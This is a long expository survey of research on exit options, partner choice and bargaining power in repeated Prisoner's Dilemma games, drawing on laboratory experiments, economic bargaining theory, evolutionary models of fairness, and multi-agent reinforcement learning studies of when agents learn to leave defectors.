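In one example, a player gets 55 for mutual cooperation, 60 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. About nine in ten strangers cooperate immediately, and the others defect once first. The average payoff is about 54, compared with about 50 if everyone defected in the first round. But players gain little from cheating in this example. With the usual payoffs and a 95% chance of survival, about nine in ten strangers would still defect for one round and the others for two. The average payoff would rise only from 2.81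 to 2.88.

Difficulty in finding a new partner can deter agents from exploiting a partner and leaving, much as the fear of unemployment can keep workers from shirking. It can replace the initial period without cooperation, but people who lose a partner through no fault of their own then also have to wait. Information may deter exploitation with smaller losses. In the model of *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players who have reached the cooperative stage can give each other a letter to show to the next partner. The letters shorten the initial period even though nobody can verify what they contain.

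Another possibility is to let people decide how much to risk. *Separating trust from cooperation in a dynamic relationship* describes a laboratory game in which players choose how much to trust a partner separately from whether to cooperate. Across six studies, cooperation was consistently higher than in comparable standard games, sometimes averaging about 95%. The players were in continuing relationships, so the studies do not show whether the method would deter exploitation by people who could leave.

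Costly openings also require pairs of defectors to stay together for a time, whereas Out-for-Tat would separate them. Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, found a broader advantage in keeping defectors together. In their model, the rule that best promotes cooperation keeps a group together only if all its members behave alike. If half of a large population cooperates and half defects, and only mixed pairs break up, the pool of strangers remains half cooperators, whereas under Out-for-Tat it falls to one third cooperators after a single round. This benefit disappears if the defectors are hit-and-run players, since they leave each other too.

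### Dependence and selectivity

The arguments about retaliation and sorting could both be right. An option to leave makes partners less dependent on each other, which should lower cooperation, but it also lets them be more selective about whom they play with, which should raise it. Boone and Macy (1999), in *Unlocking the Doors of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to separate these effects in two laboratory experiments. Participants played "Trump", a card game with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

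The first experiment compared people who could leave with people who could not. The option to leave lowered dependence and raised selectivity. Boone and Macy found that dependence and selectivity both increased cooperation, but for different reasons and among different players. The option's two effects offset each other, so overall cooperation was the same with and without it.

In the second experiment, one group could choose whether to leave a partner and the other had to leave. Having the choice made people more selective without making them less dependent on their partners, since the comparison group could not keep a partner anyway. This selectivity raised cooperation, but only among people who played defensively.

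These results show how studies of exit can reach opposite conclusions depending on what they compare free movement with. Free movement differs from permanent pairs in both dependence and selectivity, but it differs from constant reshuffling mainly in selectivity, and studies that make the second comparison are more likely to find a benefit. The first experiment also shows that the average can stay the same while different people change in opposite directions.

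Rewards might replace punishment if leaving weakens it. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) tested both in a group game. Punishment raised cooperation more than rewards did when people had to take part, but rewards had the stronger effect when participation was voluntary. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that combining rewards with free exit led people to expect better behavior from each other.

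### When people leave too often

Exit can also reduce earnings even if nobody uses it to exploit a partner. Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Decision-Making in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had the same participants play similar games with and without an exit option. The two players' combined earnings were generally lower with the option, though the size of the effect depended on the payoffs, including how unequal they were and how much the players' interests conflicted. This dependence on payoffs may explain why Orbell and Dawes instead found that people earned more in total when they could decline to play.

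Leaving can lower the players' combined earnings. Suppose the game has the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and leaving pays each player 2. If two defectors separate, their total rises from 2 to 4. If a cooperator leaves a defector, the total falls from 5 to 4, even though the cooperator gets 2 instead of nothing. If two cooperators separate because of a misunderstanding, the total falls from 6 to 4. Combined earnings are therefore a poor measure of whether exit protects an exploited player.

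Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, studied mistaken separations with 316 participants in Jena, almost all students. In each period, both partners chose between a joint project and an individual one, learned each other's choice, and then decided how much effort to make. Effort was costly and made success more likely but not certain. Neither partner learned how much effort the other had made, so they could not tell whether a failure was due to low effort or bad luck. A person who left could return in the next period but could not choose a new partner.

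The researchers varied how well people could do on their own. In two versions, they added a bonus to individual projects equal to two or four units of free effort.

| Individual project | Periods with both in joint project | Average earnings in joint project | Average earnings in individual project | Average earnings overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 100% | 7.9 | none | 7.9 |
| Could not succeed | 98% | 8.0 | −1.1 | 7.9 |
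| No bonus | 87% | 8.0 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Small bonus | 63% | 8.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Large bonus | 30% | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

People earned about a tenth less overall in the two versions with a bonus than when they had to stay, even though the bonus made individual work more profitable. Earnings fell less in the version without a bonus, and that decline could have been due to chance.

Mistaken beliefs explain much of the loss. People who left overestimated the chance that their partner would leave by about 29 percentage points with the large bonus and about 20 in the other versions. This error mattered because someone left alone in the joint project earned only about 4. With the large bonus, average earnings imply that staying was the better choice only if the partner had at least an 83% chance of staying. A moderately pessimistic person would therefore leave even when both people would have earned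 more by staying.

Few people left because they thought their partner was too lazy. In the three versions where individual projects could succeed, 158 of 178 departures came from people who expected their partner to work hard enough to make staying worthwhile, if the partner stayed too. Where leaving was harder, people seem to have left partly to punish failure, but the partners they left worked no harder when the two reunited.

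A supporter of sorting could object that people in this experiment could not find a better partner. Easy exit should still have ended the worst partnerships and preserved the better ones, but earnings in the joint project were nearly the same in every version. The experiment is good evidence that fear of being left can make easy exit harmful. It provides little evidence of hit-and-run, since nobody could leave to find a new victim.

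Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, found that the terms of a separation matter more than the right to separate. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation paid each player an average of $1.47 a round, and mutual defection paid $1.15. Players saw whether their joint task had succeeded but did not see each other's choices. Either player could end the partnership, after which both received a fixed payment in each remaining round.

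When this payment was low, people rarely left, but having the option to leave increased cooperation and total earnings. Many more left once the payment exceeded $1.00, the least a defector could get in a round, even when it was below the $1.15 average from mutual defection. Cooperation did not rise to compensate, so total earnings fell sharply. Earnings recovered as the payment increased further, because each separation then cost less.

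Wilson and Wu also tried giving the two players different amounts. When the player who left got more, the vast majority of people left at the first opportunity. Fewer people left when the other player got more, but those who started defecting were less likely to return to cooperation. A rule that gave more to whichever player had cooperated more led to very high cooperation and higher total earnings than any other version, because a defector could no longer gain by leaving first. The rule requires someone who can determine how each player behaved, and anonymous players lack that information.

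### A sure payoff for leaving

People who leave may also stop dealing with others altogether. In 1990 the economist Justin Yifu Lin proposed that China's communes had failed partly because farmers lost the right to withdraw, which removed a check on free-riding. Other economists dispute this explanation of the famine that followed. Prompted by Lin's theory, Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2021) modeled a population of cooperators, defectors and "exiters", who take a small guaranteed payoff instead of playing, in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*.

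Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets between 1 and 2 and the cooperator gets nothing. An exiter gets a fixed payoff below 1, and its partner gets nothing. If individuals meet at random and play only once, everyone ends up exiting, however small the fixed payoff is, because defectors exploit cooperators until few are left, and a small payoff is then better than none.

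The result changes if players meet repeatedly or know each other's reputations, because cooperators can then protect themselves. Exiters do better than defectors whenever the exit payoff is positive, and once the defectors have gone, cooperators can do better than exiters. Shen and colleagues found that this requires cooperators to start with a share of the population larger than the exit payoff. With an exit payoff of 0.2, a cooperator needs more than a 20% chance of meeting another cooperator to earn more than an exiter. Exit helps by removing defectors, but repeated meetings or known reputations are still needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

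In a network, the same exit option usually produces cycles. Shen and colleagues placed players on a grid, where each played with four neighbors and tended to imitate those who earned more. Defectors spread among cooperators, exiters replaced defectors because few cooperators remained to exploit, and cooperators then spread among exiters. When the exit payoff was positive but below about 0.52, all three types survived under most conditions. Above that level, everyone exited. Cooperators took over completely only in a narrow range of exit payoffs just below this threshold, or in a wider range when the reward for exploitation was close to its maximum.

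In networks with random connections, the cycles became so large that the exiters sometimes died out and defectors took over, even when the payoff for exiting was about a third of the payoff for mutual cooperation. In networks with a few highly connected players, those players tended to cooperate while the others switched between defecting and exiting.

The model makes exit more attractive than usual because mutual defection pays nothing. With the usual payoffs, two defectors get 1 each, so a very small exit payoff would not tempt them to leave. Exiters never look for new partners, so the model cannot show whether hit-and-run would spread, but it does show that leaving can displace cooperation as well as defection. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) found a similar problem in a model where players could also make costly commitments. The exit option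 made players more willing to accept commitments, but most of them then exited instead of cooperating.

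## The view that a better alternative gives an agent bargaining power

An agent with a good alternative can benefit from it without leaving or defecting, because a more dependent partner may accept worse terms and stay indefinitely. On this view, the option to leave mainly changes the terms on which people cooperate. Counting departures and defections can miss this effect, because neither may occur when one partner has settled for poor terms.

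### Dependence on both sides

Emerson equated one party's power with the other's dependence. In his account, dependence rises with how much a party wants what the other provides and falls with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. Someone building a house depends more on a lender if they badly want the house, and less if other lenders would offer the money. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when the powerful party asks for something the other does not want to give.

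Both parties usually have some power over each other. Emerson called the difference in their power a power advantage, and the average of their dependence on each other the cohesion of the relation. In the earlier example, where one agent would lose 0.5 points a round by separating and the other would lose 2, the first agent has an advantage of 1.5, and the cohesion is 1.25. If both outside options fell by half a point a round, the cohesion would rise to 1.75 but the advantage would stay the same.

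The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley had made a similar argument in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), which Emerson cites. They distinguished two standards for judging a relationship. The comparison level is what a person has come to expect from relationships in general, and it determines whether they are satisfied. The comparison level for alternatives is the worst outcome they would accept given their best alternative, and it determines whether they stay. A person who gets 5, expects 7 and could get 4 elsewhere is dissatisfied but stays, and their partner could take almost one point from them before they left.

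Emerson thought that unequal relations were unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party then tries to change the relation. Four changes would make power more equal. The weaker party can come to want less of what the stronger one provides, or it can find another source. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one, for instance because the weaker one gives it status. Or the stronger party can lose its alternatives, as when several weaker parties form a coalition and refuse to deal with it separately.

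The weaker party may also change its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands feels less burdensome, which Emerson called cost reduction. This makes the relation easier to bear, but the weaker party remains just as dependent and so just as exposed to further demands.

### What a position in a network is worth

An agent's alternatives depend on who else is available and on what alternatives those others have. Cook and Emerson (1978) therefore studied networks instead of pairs, in laboratory experiments where people bargained with those they were connected to. They found that power came from a person's position in the network and showed in that person's behavior, even when they knew neither their position nor how much power it gave them.

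Later experiments of this kind show roughly how large the effect is. Suppose three people stand in a line, neighbors can divide 24 points between them, and each person can make only one deal per round. The person in the middle ends up with about 23 of the 24 points. Each round, one of the people at the ends gets no deal and earns nothing, and so has a reason to offer the middle person 13 points instead of 12 next time. The person at the other end then has to offer 14, and so on. The person in the middle only has to take the better offer each time, which helps explain how someone can use power without knowing they have it.

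Having more potential partners does not always give a person more power. When five people are arranged in a line and can deal only with their neighbors, those in the second and fourth places get about 18 of the 24 points when they make a deal. The person in the center also has two neighbors but is in a weaker position, because each of those neighbors can deal instead with someone at the end of the line who has no other partner. The order of the deals also matters. If the two people at one end deal first, the other three form a shorter line, and the person in the middle of it can get almost everything.

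Cook and Emerson also found that people used this power less when they were concerned about equity or had formed commitments to particular partners. Commitment limits power because the bidding stops if the person in the middle keeps dealing with the same neighbor and ignores the other's offers. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments to their partners than men did.

Lawler and Yoon's *Commitment in exchange relations* proposed a theory of how people become committed to an exchange partner. It predicted that two people would have more exchanges that arouse positive emotions when their power is more equal and they depend more on each other, and that these exchanges would lead them to see their relation as a unit. They would then stay despite attractive alternatives, give each other small gifts and contribute to new joint ventures. If so, equal partners who need each other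 may be slow to take an alternative even when it offers more, while unequal partners may be quicker to leave.

### Two predictions about dividing ten points

Emerson's theory does not specify how large a share an agent with a better alternative should get. Economists have two standard answers, which differ sharply. Suppose A and B can share 10 points if they agree, and A has an alternative worth 4 points while B has none.

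One answer treats A's alternative as what A gets for as long as the two parties disagree. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If A receives *a*, the product is (*a* − 4)(10 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 7. A then gets 7 and B gets 3, so each gains 3 points over its fallback.

The other answer is the outside option principle. Suppose A and B take turns making offers, are equally impatient, and receive nothing while they talk. Without alternatives, they should settle on about 5 each. If A has an alternative worth 4 but can take it only by ending the negotiation, this does not change, because A would be giving up 5 to get 4. If the alternative were worth 6, A would leave rather than accept 5, so B would have to offer 6, but no more, since A could do no better by leaving.

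| A's alternative | A's share if the alternative is the fallback | A's share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |

The right answer depends on when A receives the alternative. If a worker has other income during a pay dispute, that income lets them hold out longer, and the first column of shares applies. If a worker has an offer of another job but would have to give up the present one to take it, the second column applies.

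Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticized economists for often using the conventional method where the outside option principle was appropriate. In their laboratory experiment, the principle predicted the results well compared with the conventional method. This is evidence against the simplest version of the bargaining-power view, in which any improvement in an agent's alternative increases the agent's share.

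The principle also exposes a gap in measuring power by dependence. If A and B split 10 points equally, and A's alternative is worth 4 while B's is worth 0, A would lose 1 point by leaving and B would lose 5. By this measure A has much more power than B, but the principle predicts that A gains nothing from it. The exchange networks are consistent with both theories, because the person in the middle of a line of three can leave one neighbor for another who offers nearly as much, or more. A test of how unequal alternatives affect bargaining power, in people or in language models, therefore needs some alternatives worth more than an equal share and some worth less.

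The outcome also depends on the rules of the negotiation. If B could make a single offer that A had to take or leave, B would offer just over 4, and A's alternative would set A's share even though it is worth less than 5. An outside option can even harm its holder. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* analyzes a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer with a low valuation can reveal it by waiting to respond, since delay hurts her less than it hurts a buyer with a high valuation. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, the low-valuation buyer may be unable to wait long enough to prove her valuation is low. Buyers with high valuations could then pass for low ones after a short delay, so they do not all accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

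### When partners cannot negotiate

Players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can only cooperate, defect or leave, so they have no way to agree on how to divide the gains. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared exchanges governed by binding agreements with reciprocal exchanges, which have none. It predicted that people would use power less in reciprocal exchange, and a laboratory experiment partly supported its specific predictions. If the prediction is right, the results from exchange networks probably overstate how much an agent could gain from its alternatives in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

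An agent could still claim more by defecting some of the time against a partner who tolerates it. Suppose one player defects in a fraction *f* of rounds while the other always cooperates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first player averages 3 + 2*f* and the second averages 3 − 3*f*. A partner whose outside option is 1 would gain by leaving only once *f* passed two thirds, when the first player would average about 4.3. A partner who could get 2.5 elsewhere would gain by leaving once *f* passed one sixth. Defections that look like simple exploitation in a count of moves could therefore be losses that a dependent partner accepts to keep the relationship.

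Wilson and Wu note that such "abusive" equilibria could arise if one partner were certain to get a larger payment after a separation, but they did not test this case. Their experiment, with 291 students at the University of Pittsburgh, instead varied the payment for both partners. The two partners shared $5 if their task succeeded and $2 if it failed, and cooperating cost a player $1. The task succeeded 98% of the time if both cooperated, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another that paid. Everyone had two partners at once, so that anyone who left one would still have something to do.

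| Payment per round after a separation | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated while still together | Rounds 2 to 5 spent together | Cooperated in round 5, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 49% | 42% | 100% | 36% |
| $0.75 | 63% | 58% | 97% | 51% |
| $0.85 | 63% | 55% | 98% | 49% |
| $0.95 | 83% | 74% | 94% | 63% |
| $1.05 | 63% | 58% | 75% | 37% |
| $1.15 | 51% | 53% | 79% | 37% |
| $1.25 | 60% | 59% | 76% | 37% |
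| $1.35 | 53% | 52% | 74% | 31% |

Overall, people cooperated more when they could leave. But among those who stayed together, cooperation did not rise or fall reliably with the size of the exit payment. It was unusually high at $0.95, but this may be due to chance, because every payment except $0.75 and $1.25 had only one session. The lack of a reliable trend fits the outside option principle, since mutual cooperation paid $1.47, more than any exit payment. This evidence is only suggestive, because the players were not negotiating and neither had a better option than the other.

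The payment had a clearer effect on what people did when they had cooperated and the task had failed. They left 4% of the time when the payment was below a dollar and 27% of the time when it was above. Wilson and Wu estimated that in the last ten games, strategies that included leaving made up about 5% of the total with the lower payments and 34% with the higher ones. People were also more lenient when they could leave, in both payment ranges. Strategies of overlooking at least one failure before punishing made up about 36% to 38% of the total, compared with 10% without an exit option.

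Wilson and Wu measured the drop and recovery in total earnings on a scale where constant mutual defection scores 0% and constant mutual cooperation scores 100%. In the last ten games, pairs offered exit payments below a dollar scored about 47% on average. The score fell to about 24% at $1.05, then rose by roughly 10 points for each extra ten cents. Mutual defection paid $1.00 nine times in ten and $2.50 otherwise, so cautious people may have preferred a sure $1.05 even though mutual defection paid more on average. At $1.35, pairs scored about 55%, less than the 62.5% they would have scored if every pair had separated immediately.

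The versions with unequal payments show why it matters who can claim the better alternative. When leaving first paid $1.25 a round and being left paid $0.75, players chose to leave in 89% of their first-round choices over the last ten games. If both left at once, chance decided who got more, so each could expect $1.00, less than they would have earned by defecting together. Neither player could use the $1.25 to demand better behavior, because any delay gave the other a chance to leave first. These games scored about −46%.

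When the same two amounts depended on who had cooperated more, 89% of players cooperated in the first round, and the games scored 77%. The amounts therefore produced both the lowest and the highest earnings in the experiment, depending on how they were assigned. A good alternative supported cooperation when players had to cooperate to qualify for it, but destroyed it when they only had to leave first.

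A smaller difference changed how people punished each other. When the player who left got $1.25 and the other got $1.35, people responded to a failed attempt to cooperate by leaving only 9% of the time and defecting 49% of the time. In the versions where both received the same payment of more than a dollar, they left 27% of the time and defected 25% of the time. Some probably hoped that their partner would leave instead, much as an employee who would receive severance pay if fired may behave badly rather than resign.

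### Why partner choice could lead to equal shares

One reply to the bargaining-power view comes from research on the evolution of fairness. Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard argued that an individual who can impose a division on a partner may still have to offer half if the partner could leave and impose the division next time.

Suppose two individuals can share 10 points, and one of them, chosen at random, makes a single offer. If the other refuses, both search for new partners and play the same game again, but searching reduces their expected payoff by a tenth. Each partner is equally likely to make the next offer, so a new partnership is worth 5 points on average, or 4.5 after the reduction. The responder refuses anything below 4.5, so the proposer offers 4.5. If searching reduced the expected payoff by only 1%, the offer would be 4.95.

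This depends on both sides having equally good alternatives. Suppose instead that some individuals always make the offers and others always respond. If every proposer offered 4.5, a responder who refused could expect only nine tenths of that from the next one, so a proposer could offer about 4 and still be accepted. The same reasoning applies to 4 and to every lower offer, until responders get almost nothing. Everyone can change partners as freely as before, but a responder's only alternative is another proposer with the same advantage. In experiments with people and in computer simulations, partner choice led to fair divisions only when outside options were equal.

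Individuals can have equal outside options even when they differ in strength. *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2015) models a population in which some individuals are stronger than others. The strong gain nothing from their strength and end up sharing equally with the weak, whatever proportion of the population is weak.

The example above suggests why. Suppose a strong individual always makes the offer when it meets a weak one, while two equals choose who offers at random. A weak individual can refuse a strong partner and wait for another weak one, with whom it would get 5 points on average. If each search reduces the payoff by 1%, strong individuals have to offer about 4.9 when half the population is weak, and about 4.5 when only a tenth is. If each search reduces the payoff by 10% and only a tenth of the population is weak, they only have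 to offer about 2.4. The chance of dealing with each other protects weak individuals, but they lose much of that protection when finding each other is slow or uses up much of the payoff.

A fair split can be unequal when partners contribute different amounts. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, modeled individuals who choose partners, produce something together and divide it. They argue that equity, which they define as reward according to contribution, arises because the other partners each individual could meet determine how the product is divided. Suppose one individual contributes 8 points and another contributes 4. The first could join someone else who contributes 8 and get half of 16. The second could join someone else who contributes 4 and get half of 8. When the two meet, they have 12 points to share, and a split of 8 and 4, which matches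 their contributions, leaves neither with a reason to look elsewhere.

Someone who demands more than this should have trouble keeping partners if people care about a partner's fairness as well as wealth. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, tested this with a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Participants chose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared. They usually chose the richer of two partners who were equally fair or equally unfair. But they preferred a poor partner who shared fairly to a rich one who was stingy, especially when wealth was likely to change.

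## Whether exploitation lasts when learning agents can see past behaviour

Agents that learn from their payoffs should try exploitation and then give it up if sorting is stronger than hit-and-run, but they should settle on exploitation if mobility mainly helps exploiters. Computer experiments can separate these possibilities because researchers can record every move from the start of training. In most of the experiments below, an agent could see the last move of anyone it was about to play, even if that move was against somebody else, so a defector could not escape its record by leaving.

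### Choosing partners from a public record

In an experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, each agent sees a list of everyone's last moves and picks a partner, who cannot refuse. One small neural network learns which partner to pick and another learns whether to cooperate. The only rewards are the game's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers describe four phases of learning, based on 14 runs.

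| Episodes (approximate) | What the agents learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 | To defect, while still choosing partners poorly | Mutual defection rises |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To choose agents that have just cooperated, and mostly to defect against them | Exploitation rises |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | To defect against partners that have just defected | Exploitation falls, and mutual cooperation rises steadily from about 7,500 |
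| 10,000 onward | To play Tit-for-Tat, in most cases | Mutual cooperation becomes the most common outcome and settles after about 15,000 |

Agents learn to defect first because a good record doesn't help them while others choose partners poorly. As agents get better at picking out recent cooperators, those with a good record get to play more games. But defection also brings higher rewards, because defectors can now find cooperators to exploit. In this second phase, agents choose partners better but most still defect.

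The rules of the game help cooperators survive this phase. Any number of agents can choose the same partner in a round, and the lowest payoff is zero, so extra games never reduce an agent's total. If ten agents choose a cooperator and eight of them exploit it, it still earns 6 points from the other two. A defector that nobody chooses plays only the game it started and can earn at most 4. If an exploited agent lost a point instead of scoring zero, the cooperator would lose 2 points overall, and exploitation might last much longer.

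Retaliation then makes exploitation less rewarding. Because records are public, a Tit-for-Tat agent punishes a partner for defecting against someone else. A defector looking for a victim sees only one past move, so it cannot tell an agent that always cooperates from a Tit-for-Tat agent that cooperated last time. As Tit-for-Tat spreads, more attempts at exploitation end in mutual defection, where the defector scores 1 instead of 4.

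When a Tit-for-Tat agent punishes a defector, it gets a defection on its own record, so fewer agents choose it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty but still benefited when others punished defectors, and in the third phase they earned the most. Their success could have made cooperation unstable, because a population of unconditional cooperators would be easy to exploit, but in these runs their number stayed fairly constant until defection had become unpopular.

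With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never recovered. Partner choice therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. The agents moved at random 5% of the time when playing and chose a partner at random 10% of the time. Raising the exploration rate took them through the phases faster but left less cooperation at the end. When the rate was too low, they never reached cooperation, even with twice as many episodes.

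Exploitation was thus a long but temporary stage of learning in the main runs. If the runs had ended just before episode 10,000, exploitation would have been the most common outcome.

### Agents that can only leave

Leung and Turrini removed the choice of partner, so their 20 agents could leave a partner only for a random new one. Each episode lasted 20 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Agents could still see a new partner's last move before playing. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) later dropped this assumption.

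In the first 500 episodes, agents learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. Between episodes 500 and 3,000, many learned to stay, either with every partner or only with cooperators. Out-for-Tat became the most common rule for leaving between episodes 3,000 and 20,000, and agents then began to cooperate or play Tit-for-Tat. By the end of that period, mutual cooperation had become more common than mutual defection. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated at episode 100,000, and the figure leveled off at about 85% in runs twice as long.

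Leung and Turrini report no phase in which exploitation was the main outcome. A likely reason is that their agents could not search for victims. An agent that leaves is paired with a random stranger, and early in training almost every stranger defects. The exploitation phase in the earlier experiment therefore seems to come from letting agents find cooperators before those cooperators have learned to protect themselves, rather than from mobility in general.

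By episode 100, most agents defected, but a few cooperating pairs had formed. Agents in these pairs each earned 60 points per episode if they stayed together throughout, compared with 20 each for paired defectors. These pairs sustained cooperation until more agents learned to leave defectors.

Leung and Turrini think agents learned Out-for-Tat before Tit-for-Tat because it is easier to learn. Staying with a cooperator is always good, and leaving a defector has no downside. An agent that retaliates can lose future cooperation, so the benefits of retaliation are harder to discover. When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat, mutual defection fell faster than when agents had to learn it, but the final level of cooperation was only slightly higher, at more than 80%.

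By the end of training, nearly half the agents combined Out-for-Tat with either Tit-for-Tat or unconditional cooperation. Agents with the same strategy label could still behave quite differently, because the labels show only which action had the higher estimated value. Agents chose actions by Boltzmann exploration, so they picked the higher-valued action more often when the gap between the estimates was larger. With the settings used here, an agent would pick that action about 73% of the time if the estimates differed by one point, and about 95% if they differed by three.

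Always Stay was the other common rule. Leung and Turrini call agents "zealots" if they keep playing with a defector even though this lowers their payoff. This is surprising for a selfish learner, but the loss may be small. If most of the agents looking for partners are defectors, a new partner will probably be no better. Staying also preserves a good partnership when a usually cooperative partner defects once while exploring. As defection becomes rare, agents get less practice at responding to it, so a poor rule can survive for a long time.

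Late in training, agents that always defected made most of the decisions to leave. This could be hit-and-run exploitation or defectors leaving each other, and the counts do not distinguish between the two.

In one run that Leung and Turrini examined closely, only two defectors remained at episode 100,000. Suppose both left after every round and no cooperating pair ever split. At first each defector has a cooperating partner, so four agents enter the pool after the round, and the two defectors have a one in three chance of being paired. Once they meet, they are the only agents in the pool, so the program keeps pairing them. On average, they would spend three rounds with cooperators before meeting. Even if they exploited a cooperator in each of those rounds, each defector would earn about 32 points in the episode (three rounds at 5 and seventeen at 1), while a steady cooperator earned 60.

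This trap is strongest in a small population, since a larger one would usually have more defectors and a larger pool. But Leung and Turrini got nearly the same results with 40 and 60 agents, so cooperation in their experiment probably did not depend on the trap.

### Cutting ties in a network

*To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) studies 1,000 agents with an average of 30 neighbors each. Each agent either cooperates with all its neighbors or defects against all of them. It learns when to cut a tie through Q-learning, but it changes its move in the game only by copying a neighbor. It does this sometimes, and is slightly more likely to if the neighbor has a higher total payoff.

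The ratio W sets how often agents reconsider their ties compared with their moves. At each step, the program updates a move with probability 1/(1 + W) and otherwise a tie. If W is 4, four in five updates concern ties. Over a million updates, the average agent then has about 200 chances to copy a neighbor and takes part in about 1,600 decisions about ties.

When W was zero, the network never changed and defection took over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As W rose, cooperation spread to games with stronger temptations to defect, and with a large enough W the whole population cooperated even in the hardest version. Defectors earn more at first, while they still have cooperating neighbors. If agents copy each other quickly, defection spreads before cooperators can cut their ties. Slower copying gives cooperators time to leave, after which defectors have little success for others to copy. Leung and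 colleagues conclude that agents should "avoid copying early success".

When either agent cuts a tie, the program picks one of the two at random and connects it to a random member of the population. The other agent gets a payoff of zero for that update. The table shows how this affects an agent deciding whether to keep a tie that its neighbor wants to keep, if half the population cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 2 and being exploited −1. The Snowdrift game has the same payoffs except that being exploited pays 1. It is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck.

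| Agent and neighbor | Prisoner's Dilemma: keep | Prisoner's Dilemma: cut | Snowdrift: keep | Snowdrift: cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cooperator with defector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defector with cooperator | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defector with defector | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperators and defectors do better by keeping cooperators and leaving defectors, a rule called Out-for-Tat. In the runs where Leung and colleagues tracked this rule, over 90% of agents learned it within the first 200,000 updates, whether or not cooperation eventually prevailed.

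What happened next depended on how many cooperators were left. Almost all agents kept using Out-for-Tat when cooperation recovered, but some switched to Always Stay when it did not. If only one agent in ten cooperates, a defector gains just 0.1 on average by cutting a tie with another defector, so chance can easily hide the benefit. But an agent that never cuts ties keeps supplying defectors with partners, which delays full cooperation.

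Leung and colleagues call Always Stay the main obstacle to full cooperation and describe it as a kind of loyalty that agents have to unlearn. But the rule could also spread because defection is widespread, and they describe the two as developing together. The runs in which they imposed Out-for-Tat are better evidence that Always Stay matters. Cooperation took over at lower values of W in those runs, and the difference was larger when agents had more neighbors.

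With the rule imposed, cooperation unexpectedly fell somewhat when W was very high. Cutting ties with defectors protected the cooperators, but agents did it so thoroughly that some pairs of defectors ended up connected only to each other. These defectors could not leave, because the model never removes an agent's last tie, and they had no cooperating neighbor to copy, so they kept defecting.

Cooperation in the most extreme Snowdrift game stopped rising at around 80%. Leung and colleagues explain that a cooperator has no reason to prefer another cooperator to a defector, because it earns the same from both. Cutting the tie is in fact worse than keeping it, because half the time the agent gets no replacement and earns nothing. Always Stay became common, and defectors kept their cooperating neighbors. If agents met at random, cooperators and defectors would earn the same when half the population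 cooperated. Changing ties therefore seems to have raised cooperation even here, but it could not remove the defectors.

The zero payoff also limits what the model can show about agents that lose a partner. An agent that loses one of 30 ties still has the other 29. If the lost partner was a defector, a payoff of zero is better than the −1 the agent would otherwise have received.

Leung and colleagues doubted that cooperation would survive so easily if agents also learned how to play, since a defector can exploit many neighbors at once. *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan et al., 2025) tested this with Sarsa, a method similar to Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. The agents learned both which neighbors to keep and how to play, and could still reach full cooperation. Whether they did still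 depended on the relative speed of the two kinds of update.

### Why refusing defectors is not enough

*Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) reduced the problem to two agents. Each agent has one neural network that decides whether to connect and another that decides whether to cooperate. They play only if both want to connect, and otherwise both get zero. When they play, each gets 1 if both cooperate and zero if both defect. An agent that exploits a cooperator by defecting gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Training lasted 200,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and the researchers repeated each condition 15 times.

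When both agents started from scratch, they learned to defect, even when they could disconnect in every round. Each chose to connect more than 80% of the time, whatever the other had done. A defector risks nothing by connecting, because its worst possible payoff is zero, which is also what it gets by disconnecting.

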